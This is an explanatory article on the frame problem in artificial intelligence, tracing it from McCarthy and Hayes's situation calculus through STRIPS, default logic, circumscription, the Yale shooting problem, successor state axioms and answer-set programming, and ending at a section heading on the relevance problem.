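# The frame problem in AI: how an agent determines what is relevant as the world changes

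## What is the frame problem and where did it come from?

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Artificial intelligence researchers encountered it in the late 1960s while trying to make machines plan by logical proof. Philosophers later extended the name to the wider question of how any thinker finds the facts relevant to a decision without going through everything it knows.

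The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a household robot that stores what it knows as sentences, including where the cup is, what color the teapot is, how warm the room is, today's date, and the position of its own arms. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, it must revise the sentences about the cup and its arms, but it can leave those about the temperature and the teapot unchanged. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that doesn't update the spoon's location now has a false belief about it. A person gets all of this right without noticing, but a system that works by proof must be given a reason to conclude that the teapot is still the same color.

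### Planning by proof

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will reach its goal. They divided intelligence into a heuristic part, which searches for a plan and its proof, and an epistemological part, which represents facts about the world in a form from which the right answer follows. Their paper deals only with representation. They imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that would check proofs supplied by a human instead of searching for its own, and act if they held up. The frame problem appeared even in this easier setting, where someone who already knows the plan still gets stuck writing out why it works.

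Their notation is the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write down a complete situation, so the program only ever holds some facts about it. A *fluent* is a fact or quantity whose value can differ from one situation to the next, and formally it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, while time(s) returns the time in s. Actions come in through result(p, a, s), which stands for the situation that comes about when person p carries out action a, starting from s. (The original has σ in place of a, because whole strategies can go there too, loops included.)

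With these pieces one can write rules about what actions do. For example, if p has key k in situation s, k fits a safe, and p is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation result(p, open the safe with k, s). Rules like this chain together, since the result of one action can be the starting point for the next. They also cover situations that never happen, so a program can work out what would follow if Mr. Smith sold his car for $250, and then advise him to keep it.

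Every changeable fact is labeled with the situation it belongs to, and the logic treats the situations before and after an action as two different objects. The drawback is that a fact about s, the situation before the action, implies nothing about result(p, a, s), the situation after it, unless an axiom connects the two.

### The telephone that might have vanished

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem with an ordinary plan in which person p, who wants to talk to person q, looks up q's number in the phone book and dials it. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary. At the start, in situation s0, p has a telephone and a phone book with q's number in it, and q is at home. They also assumed that anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it, and that if q is at home and p has a telephone, dialing q's number puts the two in conversation.

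The conclusion does not follow. The rule about dialing applies in s1, the situation after the look-up, only if q is at home and p has a telephone in s1, but the premises establish these facts only for s0. Nothing in the axioms rules out the possibility that looking up a number causes p to lose the telephone or q to leave home. They completed the proof by expanding the rule about looking up numbers to include what the action does not change, namely that q stays wherever q was and p keeps whatever p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc" and returned to them in a later section under the heading "The Frame Problem".

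McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn conditions stating that a certain action does not change a certain fluent. A program that knows 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could need up to 100,000 of them. If each action changes five fluents, 500 statements describe what changes and 99,500 describe what doesn't. Adding one more action means writing five more statements about its effects and 995 about what it leaves unchanged.

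These statements of non-effect are *frame axioms*. The usual illustration has two actions, painting and moving. The effects are easy to state: after Paint(x, c), object x has color c, and after Move(x, p), object x is at position p. Now let an object start out red and in the house, paint it blue, and move it to the garden. One would like to conclude that it is blue and in the garden. Only the garden follows, because the axioms leave open the possibility that moving the object changed its color. Two frame axioms close the gap:

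- If x has color c, then x still has color c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, then x is still at position p after Paint(x, c).

McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, wrote the same pair for blocks in the notation of the situation calculus, with l for a location and without naming the person who acts:

```
color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)
loc(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = loc(x, s)
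```

He needed two more frame axioms, because moving one block doesn't move the others and painting one block doesn't change the others' colors. That makes four, or mn, for two kinds of action and two kinds of property.

Writing four axioms for a toy world of blocks is manageable, but a general database of common sense would need far more because it covers many actions and many properties. In the abstract of the same paper, McCarthy argues that there must be some way around this, since people are not conscious of knowing huge numbers of frame facts and leave them out when they explain to each other what an action does. The axioms also have exceptions. Moving an object does change its color if the mover drops it into a pot of paint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so even an axiom that looked complete has to be revised.

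### Frames, assignments and "normally"

The remedy that gave the problem its name borrows from programming. When a program executes the statement x := 5, the variable x takes the value 5 and every other variable keeps the value it had. No programmer adds a line to say that y stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes proposed treating the world in this way. The designer declares a number of fluents as belonging to a *frame*, describes each action by naming the fluents it changes, and presumes that the rest of the frame stays put. In their example, a person p who goes from x to y performs the assignment

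```
location(p) := tryfor(y, x)
```

where tryfor(y, x) has the value y if p can get there and x if something bars the way. Everything else about the unchanged world follows from the general properties of assignment.

McCarthy's 1987 draft has the axioms behind this. After an assignment, the variable on the left has its new value, and any different variable keeps its old one. The statement about different variables replaces all the frame axioms, so the number of axioms drops to roughly the number of actions. However, before the system can conclude that painting a block leaves it in place, it must be able to prove that the block's color and location are different variables. McCarthy was more bothered by the rigidity, since someone has to decide in advance which fluents are basic and which frame each belongs to. He wanted machines that could learn facts one at a time, as people do, but a machine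 told about a new kind of fluent would first have to find out where to attach it. The 1969 paper already contained a related worry, that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. For example, the spoon's position is independent of the cup's when the spoon is on the table, but depends on it when the spoon is in the cup.

The "frame" is a frame of reference, like the co-ordinate frame in geometry, in which one co-ordinate can change while the others stay fixed. It is unrelated to Marvin Minsky's frames, a term he used in the 1970s for data structures that store what is typical of a familiar kind of scene. People confuse the two often enough that *The Frame Problem*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that the problem "has nothing to do with frames". McCarthy came to think that "persistence problem",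 a name others had begun using, might have been better. He also conceded that the 1969 paper had not explained the problem clearly enough, which may partly explain what later happened to the term.

A quite different remedy in the same paper uses a new logical operator, "normally". One can write down what normally happens after an action, then conclude that it probably happens if this is consistent with everything else in the system. For example, if q is at home, p's dialing normally leads to a conversation. The program may infer that it probably will, unless it also contains the statement that the phone system is out of order (the paper's predicate is "kaput") and the rule that a broken phone system prevents conversations. Applied to the frame problem, the operator would let a program assume that fluents normally keep their values.

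This is more flexible than declaring frames, since nobody needs to list the exceptions beforehand, but it had no working theory behind it yet. No general procedure can decide whether a statement is consistent with an arbitrary set of others, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested settling for whatever a particular proof procedure could establish. They also expected such a system to conclude occasionally that something is both probably true and probably false, which should set off a search for the contradiction. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". A third suggestion, which they had not explored in any detail, came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on counterfactuals. It was to assume that every true-or-false fluent carries over to the new situation and then repair the inconsistencies that result. Logicians needed another two decades and several false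 starts to make the default assumption dependable.

In *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Hayes restated the frame problem as one of finding adequate "laws of motion", meaning rules by which a robot infers facts about a new situation from facts about the old one. He was optimistic about a general solution because the world is fairly stable. If most actions change only a small part of it, then some general rule for carrying facts forward ought to exist, and the many separate frame axioms are a clumsy substitute for that rule.

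McCarthy's 1987 notes describe the opposite case, a world where it is completely random which actions affect which fluents, and where each effect depends on the values of all the other fluents. Showing that a fluent is unchanged after a sequence of actions may then require tracing every fluent through every step. McCarthy commented that humans could not easily tell what had changed in such a world either. That seems right, and it means that any solution relies on some regularity in the world as well as on clever notation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later disputed whether "most things stay the same" is even a definite claim.

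### Three problems under one name

People who say they have solved the frame problem, or that nobody can, often mean different problems. The version described so far is the *representational* frame problem, which is how to state what actions leave unchanged without writing a frame axiom for each case. The *inferential* frame problem is how to compute what holds after an action without working through every unchanged fact. A system can do well on the first and still be far too slow, because stating facts briefly doesn't guarantee that the system can reason with them quickly.

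Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, uses a murder to illustrate the difference between the representational and inferential frame problems. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. The tea was clean beforehand, so the milk must have been poisoned. To derive her death from the poisoned milk, a program uses the rule that a living person who drinks something poisoned dies. The rule applies only if the aunt was alive when she drank, but the program has only the fact that she was alive at the start, before the milk went in. It therefore needs a frame axiom stating that mixing substances leaves living people alive. The representational problem is how many such axioms someone has to write. The inferential problem is the work of using them, since the program has to carry each fact it needs, one by one, past every action in between.

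This hardly matters in a two-step murder, but after 1,000 actions, a proof that considers each action separately takes 1,000 steps to show that one fluent has kept its value. McCarthy believed that a well-chosen formalism would greatly shorten such proofs. For example, if all 1,000 actions only move blocks, a system that can reason about the whole sequence as one object can show in a single step that no block has changed color.

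The *relevance problem*, which is wider than either, is how to find what bears on a decision without examining everything one knows. Even an agent with perfect frame axioms and unlimited patience in using them would face it when choosing which of its million facts to think about first. Daniel Dennett raised a version of the problem in 1978, and Fodor raised another in 1983. Many writers call it the "epistemological frame problem", which is confusing because McCarthy and Hayes used "epistemological" for the part of intelligence that concerns representation, so the original frame problem was already epistemological in their sense.

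Eric Lormand's encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* records that two AI researchers, Drew McDermott and Hayes himself, objected to the wider use because they saw no connection between the philosophers' issues and the original problem. Their objection is fair as a point about the 1969 paper, which did not discuss how to choose what to think about. A logician can find a compact way to write down non-effects without addressing relevance. But the robot at the cupboard faces both difficulties at once, and a solution to one is easy to mistake for a solution to the other, so the two have separate names.

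### The spoon and the torn page

Attempts to solve the representational problem run into two related problems. One is the *ramification problem*, which is how to account for the indirect effects of an action. When the robot lifts the cup out of the cupboard, the spoon inside the cup moves too, although a description of lifting a cup wouldn't normally mention spoons. One of McCarthy's frame axioms for blocks says that moving x leaves the location of every other object unchanged. This is true for blocks standing side by side, but applied to the cup, it implies that the spoon stays in the cupboard. If the system also has a rule that a container's contents are wherever the container is, it can prove that the spoon is in two places. So a rule that everything stays the same unless an action changes it must also cover changes that nobody listed. One could add the spoon to the description of lifting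 a cup, but then the tea and anything else in the cup would have to be added too, which brings back the long lists that the rule was supposed to remove.

The *qualification problem* is how to cope with the endless list of conditions an action needs in order to succeed. In the telephone example, p looks up q's number, and McCarthy and Hayes listed ways for the plan to go wrong. The page with the number may be torn out, the entry may be inked over or misprinted, or q may have got a telephone only last week. Perhaps p is blind, the phone system is down, or q has suddenly fallen ill. One can add a condition to the axiom for each of these, and then think of another. McCarthy and Hayes considered this a serious problem for artificial intelligence. It was the main reason for introducing "normally", and the frame problem was a further application.

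When an agent has to act, the ramification problem is working out what else will change if the action works, while the qualification problem is working out whether the action will work at all. Most of the time, it is sensible to assume that it will and go ahead.

### Agents, language models and their limits

These terms come from logic, but researchers now also apply them to systems that have no axioms. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, relates the models' mistakes to the frame, ramification and qualification problems, and treats all three as still difficult for the models.

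A *language model* is a neural network (a web of simple connected units that learns from data) that has learned to predict text. It can also answer questions or direct an agent's actions. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the context window of Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, as 1,000,000 tokens. An *agent*, such as the robot at the cupboard, is a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more narrowly, as one that also makes plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight. The agents that Tirmazi and colleagues describe are programs that repeatedly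 call a language model and execute the actions it specifies. Such an agent can keep a record of everything it has seen and done. But at each step the model works only from the part of that record that the agent puts into the context window, so it can't use the line about the spoon if the agent leaves that line out.

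## How can logic say that everything else stays the same?

The law of inertia is the default assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. It covers painting, moving and every other action, so it could replace a long list of frame axioms, but the "unless" is hard to express in logic.

A law that every fluent keeps its value after every action contradicts the rule that painting a red object blue makes it blue. The law therefore needs exceptions, which could be written as conditions: an object keeps its color if the action isn't painting it, isn't dyeing it, doesn't drop it into a pot of paint, and so on. But a program then has to prove every condition before it can conclude that the object keeps its color. Reiter (1978) shows the same problem with birds in *On Reasoning by Default*. Under the rule that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on,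 a program told only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that Tweety flies, because it can't prove that Tweety isn't a penguin.

People instead assume that the color stays the same, and drop the assumption if they hear about the pot of paint. Classical logic doesn't allow this because it is *monotonic*: whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, since the premises used in the proof are still there. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who meets an advisor on typical Thursdays. The student concludes that they will meet next Thursday, then learns that the advisor will be out of town and has to withdraw the conclusion. A logic in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion is *non-monotonic*. Several researchers built such logics around 1980, hoping, among other things,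 to state the law of inertia.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Before that, there was a way to get the effect of the law without stating it. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. Each action has a *delete list* of facts to remove and an *add list* of facts to put in. For an object A that starts out red and in the house, the two actions look like this:

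| Action | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Paint A blue | A is red | A is blue |
| Move A to the garden | A is in the house | A is in the garden |

After both actions, the list contains "A is blue" and "A is in the garden". The program left the color alone without checking whether moving A changes it, which is why people call this the "sleeping dog" strategy. The strategy is fast because the work depends on the length of the two lists, not on how many other facts there are. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested treating actions like assignments in a program, and STRIPS does roughly that.

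Thielscher notes that the method suits only problems in which the agent can get complete information about the state of the world. The lists also have to be right, which can be impossible. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, describes a robot in front of two adjacent windows. It is next to neither, and its goal is to be next to the first but not the second. (He suggests imagining a sniper across the street and blinds drawn only on the first window.) If the robot goes to the first window, it may or may not end up next to the second too, depending on where it stops. A program that assumes unlisted facts stay the same carries forward the old fact that the robot isn't next to the second window, and so counts the plan as successful.

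STRIPS does not explain when leaving a fact alone is justified. Its code assumes that facts stay the same unless an action changes them, and the logicians wanted to write that assumption down.

### Reiter's frame default

Reiter described the "STRIPS assumption" as the rule that an action leaves every relation unaffected unless one can deduce otherwise. To show that a cube is still in its place after someone paints a box, a program tries to prove that the cube is *not* in its place. If it fails, it concludes that the cube hasn't moved. Reiter credited the idea to Erik Sandewall, who had proposed an operator called UNLESS in 1972.

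People reason similarly when they read an airline timetable. If it shows no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow, they conclude that there isn't one, so the airline doesn't have to print the huge list of flights it doesn't offer. Failing to find a positive fact in the timetable justifies a negative one, much as failing to prove that a fact about the cube has changed justifies believing that it hasn't.

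Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1980, turned this into *default logic*. A default theory contains ordinary axioms and also *defaults*, which are rules with an extra condition about consistency. The *frame default*, written for color, is:

```
color(x, c, s)  :  M color(x, c, result(a, s))
----------------------------------------------
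          color(x, c, result(a, s))
```

M means "it is consistent to assume that". Under this default, if x has color c before an action, and it is consistent to assume that x has color c afterwards, the agent concludes that it does. Position can have a matching default, or a single scheme can cover any property.

When someone paints A blue, the effect axiom makes A blue. Since nothing has two colors at once, assuming that A is still red would be inconsistent, so the default doesn't apply to red. The default does apply to A's position, because nothing contradicts the assumption that A is still in the house. When someone then moves A to the garden, the default applies to A's color but not its position, so A stays blue. If the program later learns that the mover dropped A into red paint, and knows what that does, assuming that A is still blue becomes inconsistent, and the program withdraws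 that conclusion without any change to the default.

The definition looks circular, because a default applies if its assumption is consistent with everything one can derive, but what one can derive depends on which defaults apply. Reiter avoids this by guessing a set of sentences E and applying exactly those defaults whose assumptions are consistent with E. If the sentences derived are exactly those in E, then E is an *extension* of the theory, a coherent description of the world that follows the defaults.

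A theory can have more than one extension. In a well-known example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Nixon is both. He is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other. Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and working inside it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that there is no procedure for isolating a single extension, so they counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension. We then can't conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems reasonable, but their definition becomes a problem when one of the extensions is absurd.

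### McCarthy and the abnormal

McCarthy's own proposal stays closer to ordinary logic. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, which appeared in a journal in 1986, uses a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". For painting and moving blocks, the main axioms are:

```
¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) → location(x, result(e, s)) = location(x, s)
¬ab(aspect2(x, e, s)) → color(x, result(e, s)) = color(x, s)
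ab(aspect1(x, move(x, l), s))
ab(aspect2(x, paint(x, c), s))
```

The first two lines keep x's location and color the same through event e unless x is abnormal in the relevant respect. The last two make a block abnormal with respect to location when it is moved, and with respect to color when it is painted. Other axioms give the new location and color. The "aspects" keep the abnormalities separate, so a block that is abnormal because it has changed color isn't automatically free to change location too.

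The axioms so far allow everything to be abnormal. *Circumscription* adds an axiom that limits *ab* to as few things as the other axioms allow. A *model* is a complete way for things to be that satisfies the axioms. Models are compared by which abnormalities they have rather than how many, so a model is *minimal* if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A sentence follows if it is true in all minimal models. When someone paints A, the axioms force an abnormality in A's color but none in its location, so A should stay where it is.

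McCarthy saw an advantage over default logic. The added axiom is itself a formula of second-order logic, which allows statements about all predicates, so a program needn't step outside the logic to check for consistency. He admitted that some conclusions were unwanted, such as that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned any. The axioms above, together with a few more about which moves are possible, don't solve the frame problem for blocks that can be moved and painted, although McCarthy stated that they do.

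### The gun that unloads itself

Hanks and McDermott noticed that logicians had studied the technical properties of these logics closely, while people with practical problems used default rules loosely and hoped the logic would support them. Hardly anyone had checked whether it did. They wrote axioms for a short story, now known as the *Yale shooting problem* after their university, in which a person is alive at the start and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots.

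There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the first situation, S0.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive.
4. Any fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

S1 is the situation after loading, S2 the situation after waiting, and S3 the situation after shooting. Nothing in the axioms makes waiting abnormal, so we would expect the gun to stay loaded and the person to die.

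We can find the minimal models by starting at the beginning and assuming that things are normal wherever possible. Loading is normal with respect to being alive, so the person is alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by axiom 2. Waiting is normal with respect to both facts, so the person is alive and the gun is loaded in S2. Axiom 3 then forces an abnormality, and the person is dead in S3.

We can also start at the end and assume first that the *shooting* is normal with respect to being alive. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun isn't loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 the waiting must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Everything else can be normal, and the person is alive in S3.

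| Situation | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun *not* loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in S2, the shooting is abnormal, and if it isn't, the waiting is. Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so neither set contains the other and both models are minimal. The only conclusions are those that hold in both models: the person is alive in S1 and S2, the gun is loaded in S1, and the person is either alive or dead in S3.

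Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem doesn't depend on circumscription. They replaced it with a default that assumes every event is normal if that is consistent, and got two extensions corresponding to the two models. The same happened in a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent. The problem isn't specific to the shooting example either. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, reports that McCarthy's theory of blocks also has unintended minimal models. By one of McCarthy's axioms, a move is abnormal if another block is already at the destination. Suppose someone paints block B and then tries to move block C to the spot where block A is standing. One would expect A to stay put and the move to fail. But in another minimal model, a different abnormality replaces the failed move. A changes location while someone is painting B, and the move then succeeds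 because the spot is empty.

The expected models are those in which abnormalities come as late as possible. In the story of the gun, assuming normality in the earliest situations first gives the right model. Yoav Shoham called such models *chronologically minimal* and built a logic around them, while Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that can favor earlier events. Hanks and McDermott doubted that this rescued the original idea. If years pass between the waiting and the shot, one might reasonably assume that the gun is no longer loaded. More fundamentally, they objected that someone first has to work out which conclusions are right, and then find a rule of minimization that produces them. The rule about time is then the real theory of reasoning, and the general-purpose logic adds little.

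I think that objection holds against the hope of 1980, which was that a small, all-purpose addition to logic would capture "normally".

 It has less force against the narrower aim of solving the frame problem, where a rule about time might be all that anyone needs.

### Only paint changes colors

Some researchers went back to ordinary logic and asked a different question. A frame axiom starts from an action and lists what it leaves alone. One can instead start from a change and list the actions that could have caused it. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987, and Schubert developed them under the name *explanation closure*. His axiom for color is, in slightly simplified notation:

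```
color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬color(x, c, result(a, s))
    → a = Paint(x, c′) or a = Dye(x, c′), for some color c′
```

If x stops having color c, then someone painted or dyed it. It follows that if an action was neither painting nor dyeing x, then x kept its color. Moving A to the garden is neither, so A is still blue. The proof also needs axioms that make actions with different names different actions, because otherwise moving A could be the same action as painting it.

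Explanation closure saves space because few actions change any given fluent, while any given action leaves most fluents unchanged. Effect axioms already amount to "an object changes color *if* someone paints or dyes it", and explanation closure roughly changes "if" to "if and only if". Schubert concluded that the closure axioms take about as much space as the effect axioms. He called the argument intuitive and empirical because it relies on a sensible choice of fluents and actions. He noted that Fodor seemed to want a guarantee that such a choice exists.

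Explanation closure also handles ignorance better than minimization does. Suppose a robot drops a vase and knows that fragile things break when dropped, but doesn't know whether the vase is fragile. If the robot reasons by minimizing change, it concludes that the vase didn't break and therefore wasn't fragile. If it instead uses the closure axiom that things break only if the robot drops them, it correctly leaves open whether the vase broke. If it later finds the vase broken, it can infer that it dropped the vase.

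### One axiom per fluent

Reiter combined the effects and the closure into a single formula in a 1991 paper, whose title promises "a simple solution (sometimes)". The result is a *successor state axiom*, one for each fluent. In the form that Thielscher gives, with do(a, s) in place of result(a, s), it is:

```
F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))
```

Here γ⁺ describes all the circumstances in which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ all those in which an action makes it false. So F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. If painting is the only thing that affects color, the axiom for color is:

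```
color(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡
    a = Paint(x, c)
    ∨ (color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (a = Paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c))
```

Start again with A red and in the house. After Paint(A, blue), the first line on the right is true for blue, so A is blue. For red, the first line is false, and the second is false too, since someone has just painted A a different color. So A is no longer red. Then comes Move(A, garden). No move is a painting, so γ⁺ and γ⁻ are both false, and the axiom shrinks to

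```
color(A, c, do(Move(A, garden), s)) ≡ color(A, c, s)
```

A keeps its color. This is the frame axiom for moving and color, but nobody had to write it. The same formula yields the corresponding statement for every other action except painting.

The world of painting and moving needs two successor state axioms, one for color and one for position. In the earlier example of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, 1,000 such axioms, which contain the 500 effects, replace the 99,500 frame axioms. Further axioms are needed to state that the actions are distinct. Stating this for each pair of the 100 action names would take 4,950 axioms, but McCarthy had pointed out a more compact method, which is to give each name its own number and use arithmetic to show that the numbers differ.

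The saving makes it harder to add new knowledge to the program. If someone introduces dyeing, the designer can't just add an axiom that dyeing changes an object's color, because that contradicts the existing axiom that only painting does. The designer has to change the existing formula for color. The logic is monotonic again, so adding an axiom can't remove an old conclusion. McCarthy had wanted machines that could take in facts one at a time, and default logic is closer to that.

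### Carrying the whole state forward

Successor state axioms deal with the representational frame problem. Thielscher argues that the inferential problem remains, because a proof still has to carry each fact forward one action at a time. If a plan has 1,000 actions and its last step depends on 20 facts from the start, the proof has to apply axioms 20,000 times just to show that those facts haven't changed.

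One remedy is to write a single axiom for each action, covering all fluents together. This requires treating a fluent, such as "the aunt is alive", as an object that axioms can refer to. In the story of the poisoned tea, suppose the complete list of what holds at the start is that the nephew is alive, the aunt is alive and the milk is poisoned. Applying the axiom for mixing once gives the complete new list, with "the tea is poisoned" added. Applying the axiom for drinking once then removes "the aunt is alive". But this works only if the starting list is complete. Otherwise, the program must again carry the facts forward one by one.

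Thielscher's *fluent calculus* removes this restriction by treating the whole state as one object, put together from fluents with the symbol ∘, which works much like "and". The starting state of the familiar example is

```
State(S0) = color(A, red) ∘ at(A, house) ∘ z
```

where z stands for everything else that holds, whether or not the program knows what it is. A *state update axiom* then describes an action by the difference between the state before it and the state after it. For painting an object x that has color c′ in situation s, it looks like this:

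```
State(do(Paint(x, c), s)) ∘ color(x, c′) = State(s) ∘ color(x, c)
```

The new state plus the old color equals the old state plus the new color. Substituting the starting state gives color(A, blue) ∘ at(A, house) ∘ z as the state after the painting. The position and everything in z carry over in one step, so the 20,000 steps become 1,000. This is almost a STRIPS delete list and add list, but it uses ordinary logic and doesn't require complete information. Thielscher gives a mechanical procedure for producing such axioms from effect axioms, and proves the result essentially equivalent to successor state axioms. The procedure works only for deterministic actions that cannot have infinitely many effects.

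How much a program needs this depends on how it searches. Schubert had already argued that explanation closure lets a program skip the intermediate situations. If an object was blue at the start of a plan and isn't at the end, some step must have painted or dyed it. So a program can check the plan for such a step, and if there is none, the object is still blue. In his example, a robot that delivers letters doesn't have to prove after each delivery that the other letters are still in the bag. When it is time to deliver a particular letter, it looks up whether it has already delivered that one. With a good index of past actions, this takes about the same time however long the plan is. But Schubert also saw a use for keeping an up-to-date picture of the world. A robot planning to fetch a light bulb from the basement might notice that it will pass the tool shelf, and pick up the hammer it needs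 for another job.

### How the frame default came back

By 1987, Reiter's frame default seemed to have failed. Nobody had used it to describe a specific domain, no software could reason with default theories, and explanation closure seemed to make them unnecessary. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had never tested it. When they restated their story in default logic, they used a default to minimize McCarthy's abnormality predicate instead of using Reiter's rule.

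The rescue came from the programming language Prolog, which has a form of negation called *negation as failure*: "not p" succeeds if the attempt to prove p fails. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that Prolog rules with this negation correspond to Reiter's defaults. So partial implementations of default logic had existed when Reiter published his paper, and it hadn't occurred to anyone to use them that way. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz then defined *answer sets*, which are essentially Reiter's extensions for programs made of simple rules. Their programs have two kinds of negation, "not p" for a failure to establish p and "¬p" for the fact that p is false. The frame default for color becomes one line:

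```
color(X, C, T+1) ← color(X, C, T), not ¬color(X, C, T+1)
```

If X has color C at time T, and nothing shows that X lacks that color at the next moment, X still has it at that moment.

In such programs the effects of actions are also written as rules, and a rule works in only one direction. This eliminates the unexpected model in which the gun unloads itself, which came from reading axiom 3 backwards, from the person's survival to an unloaded gun. If the effect of shooting were kept as an ordinary implication, the frame default would have the same problem. But a rule that derives death from shooting a loaded gun cannot be used to derive an unloaded gun from survival. Nothing then shows that the gun is unloaded after the waiting, so it stays loaded, the shot kills, and there is only one answer set.

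*Answer set solvers*, such as clingo, made this practical. They use search methods from fast programs for propositional logic, and they can list every answer set of a program. To find a plan, a user describes the actions and the goal, and the solver looks for an answer set in which the goal comes true. By 2001 this method was the basis of the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which maneuvered the shuttle in space. The RCS Advisor checked whether the crew could still maneuver if several parts of the system failed. One of its rules is a frame default by which the signal on a wire keeps its value unless something shows otherwise.

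The RCS Advisor's designers had reason to prefer the frame default to explanation closure, because the default allows for indirect effects and explanation closure isn't straightforward to extend to them. Flipping a switch, for example, directly changes only the switch's position, and all other changes follow from rules about how the system works. Lifschitz considers the default "fully exonerated". He helped to create answer sets, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a working program for a real and complicated machine is better evidence than another example about blocks.

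### What the designer has to know already

All of these methods require someone to choose the fluents, name the actions, and write down what each action does. A non-monotonic rule lets a program retract its conclusion about the color when information about the pot of paint is added, but only if someone has already specified what paint does. One limitation of the basic situation calculus, according to Brachman and Levesque (2005), is that it covers only known actions, with no hidden external events.

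Ramifications put the list under strain, because the effects of an action depend on what happens to be connected to what. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, uses the water supply of a power plant. If the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank called the header. Someone turns on the pump. The rule has to remain true, and if one asks only for as little change as possible, there are three ways to keep it true:

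- Water enters the header.
- The power supply breaks down.
- The pump breaks down.

Each outcome involves one further change, so minimizing change doesn't determine which is right, although any engineer would know. McIlraith reads the rule as running in one direction, from causes to an effect, so it describes when water enters the header but not when pumps break. This reading lets her compile the rules and the direct effects into successor state axioms automatically.

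The same method would work for the spoon in the cup if the rule is that a container's position determines the position of its contents. The axiom for the spoon's position would then cover lifting the cup, though someone still has to supply the rule. But the method requires that the fluents form layers, with each layer depending only on those before it. The method can't handle two blocks glued together, because each moves when the other does, and so their positions depend on each other.

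In Schubert's robot world, an axiom says that an object changes location only if the robot walks and either is that object or is carrying it. If the robot only picks up a box, it follows that nothing else has changed location. This works for a laboratory but is false in a town, where buses move without the robot. Adding more possible causes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that someone plans to wait for a bus and pay the fare with the money in their pocket. If theft is added as a possible explanation for missing money, one can no longer prove that the plan will work, because waiting for a bus doesn't rule out being robbed in the meantime. Schubert concluded that the approach works well only where "the actions capable of effecting salient change are fully and reliably known".

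He thought probabilities were the most promising approach. People know that a penny on the sidewalk is much more likely to be there tomorrow than a dollar bill, and that a car parked on a residential street at night will probably stay longer than one outside a supermarket on a weekday. They know this partly from observation and partly because they understand why people pick up money and drive home from shops. The law of inertia, as a default, implies that the penny and the dollar bill will both still be there tomorrow, because the program has no information to the contrary.

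## Why is it hard to tell what is relevant?

Suppose a designer has managed to complete a robot's database, which covers pots of paint, spoons in cups, thieves at bus stops, and even the odds that a dollar bill will still be on the sidewalk tomorrow. Before each action, the robot still has to find the few relevant facts among millions in time to act. This is the relevance problem, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Hubert Dreyfus and Jerry Fodor each gave a different reason for thinking it is hard.

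### Three robots and a bomb

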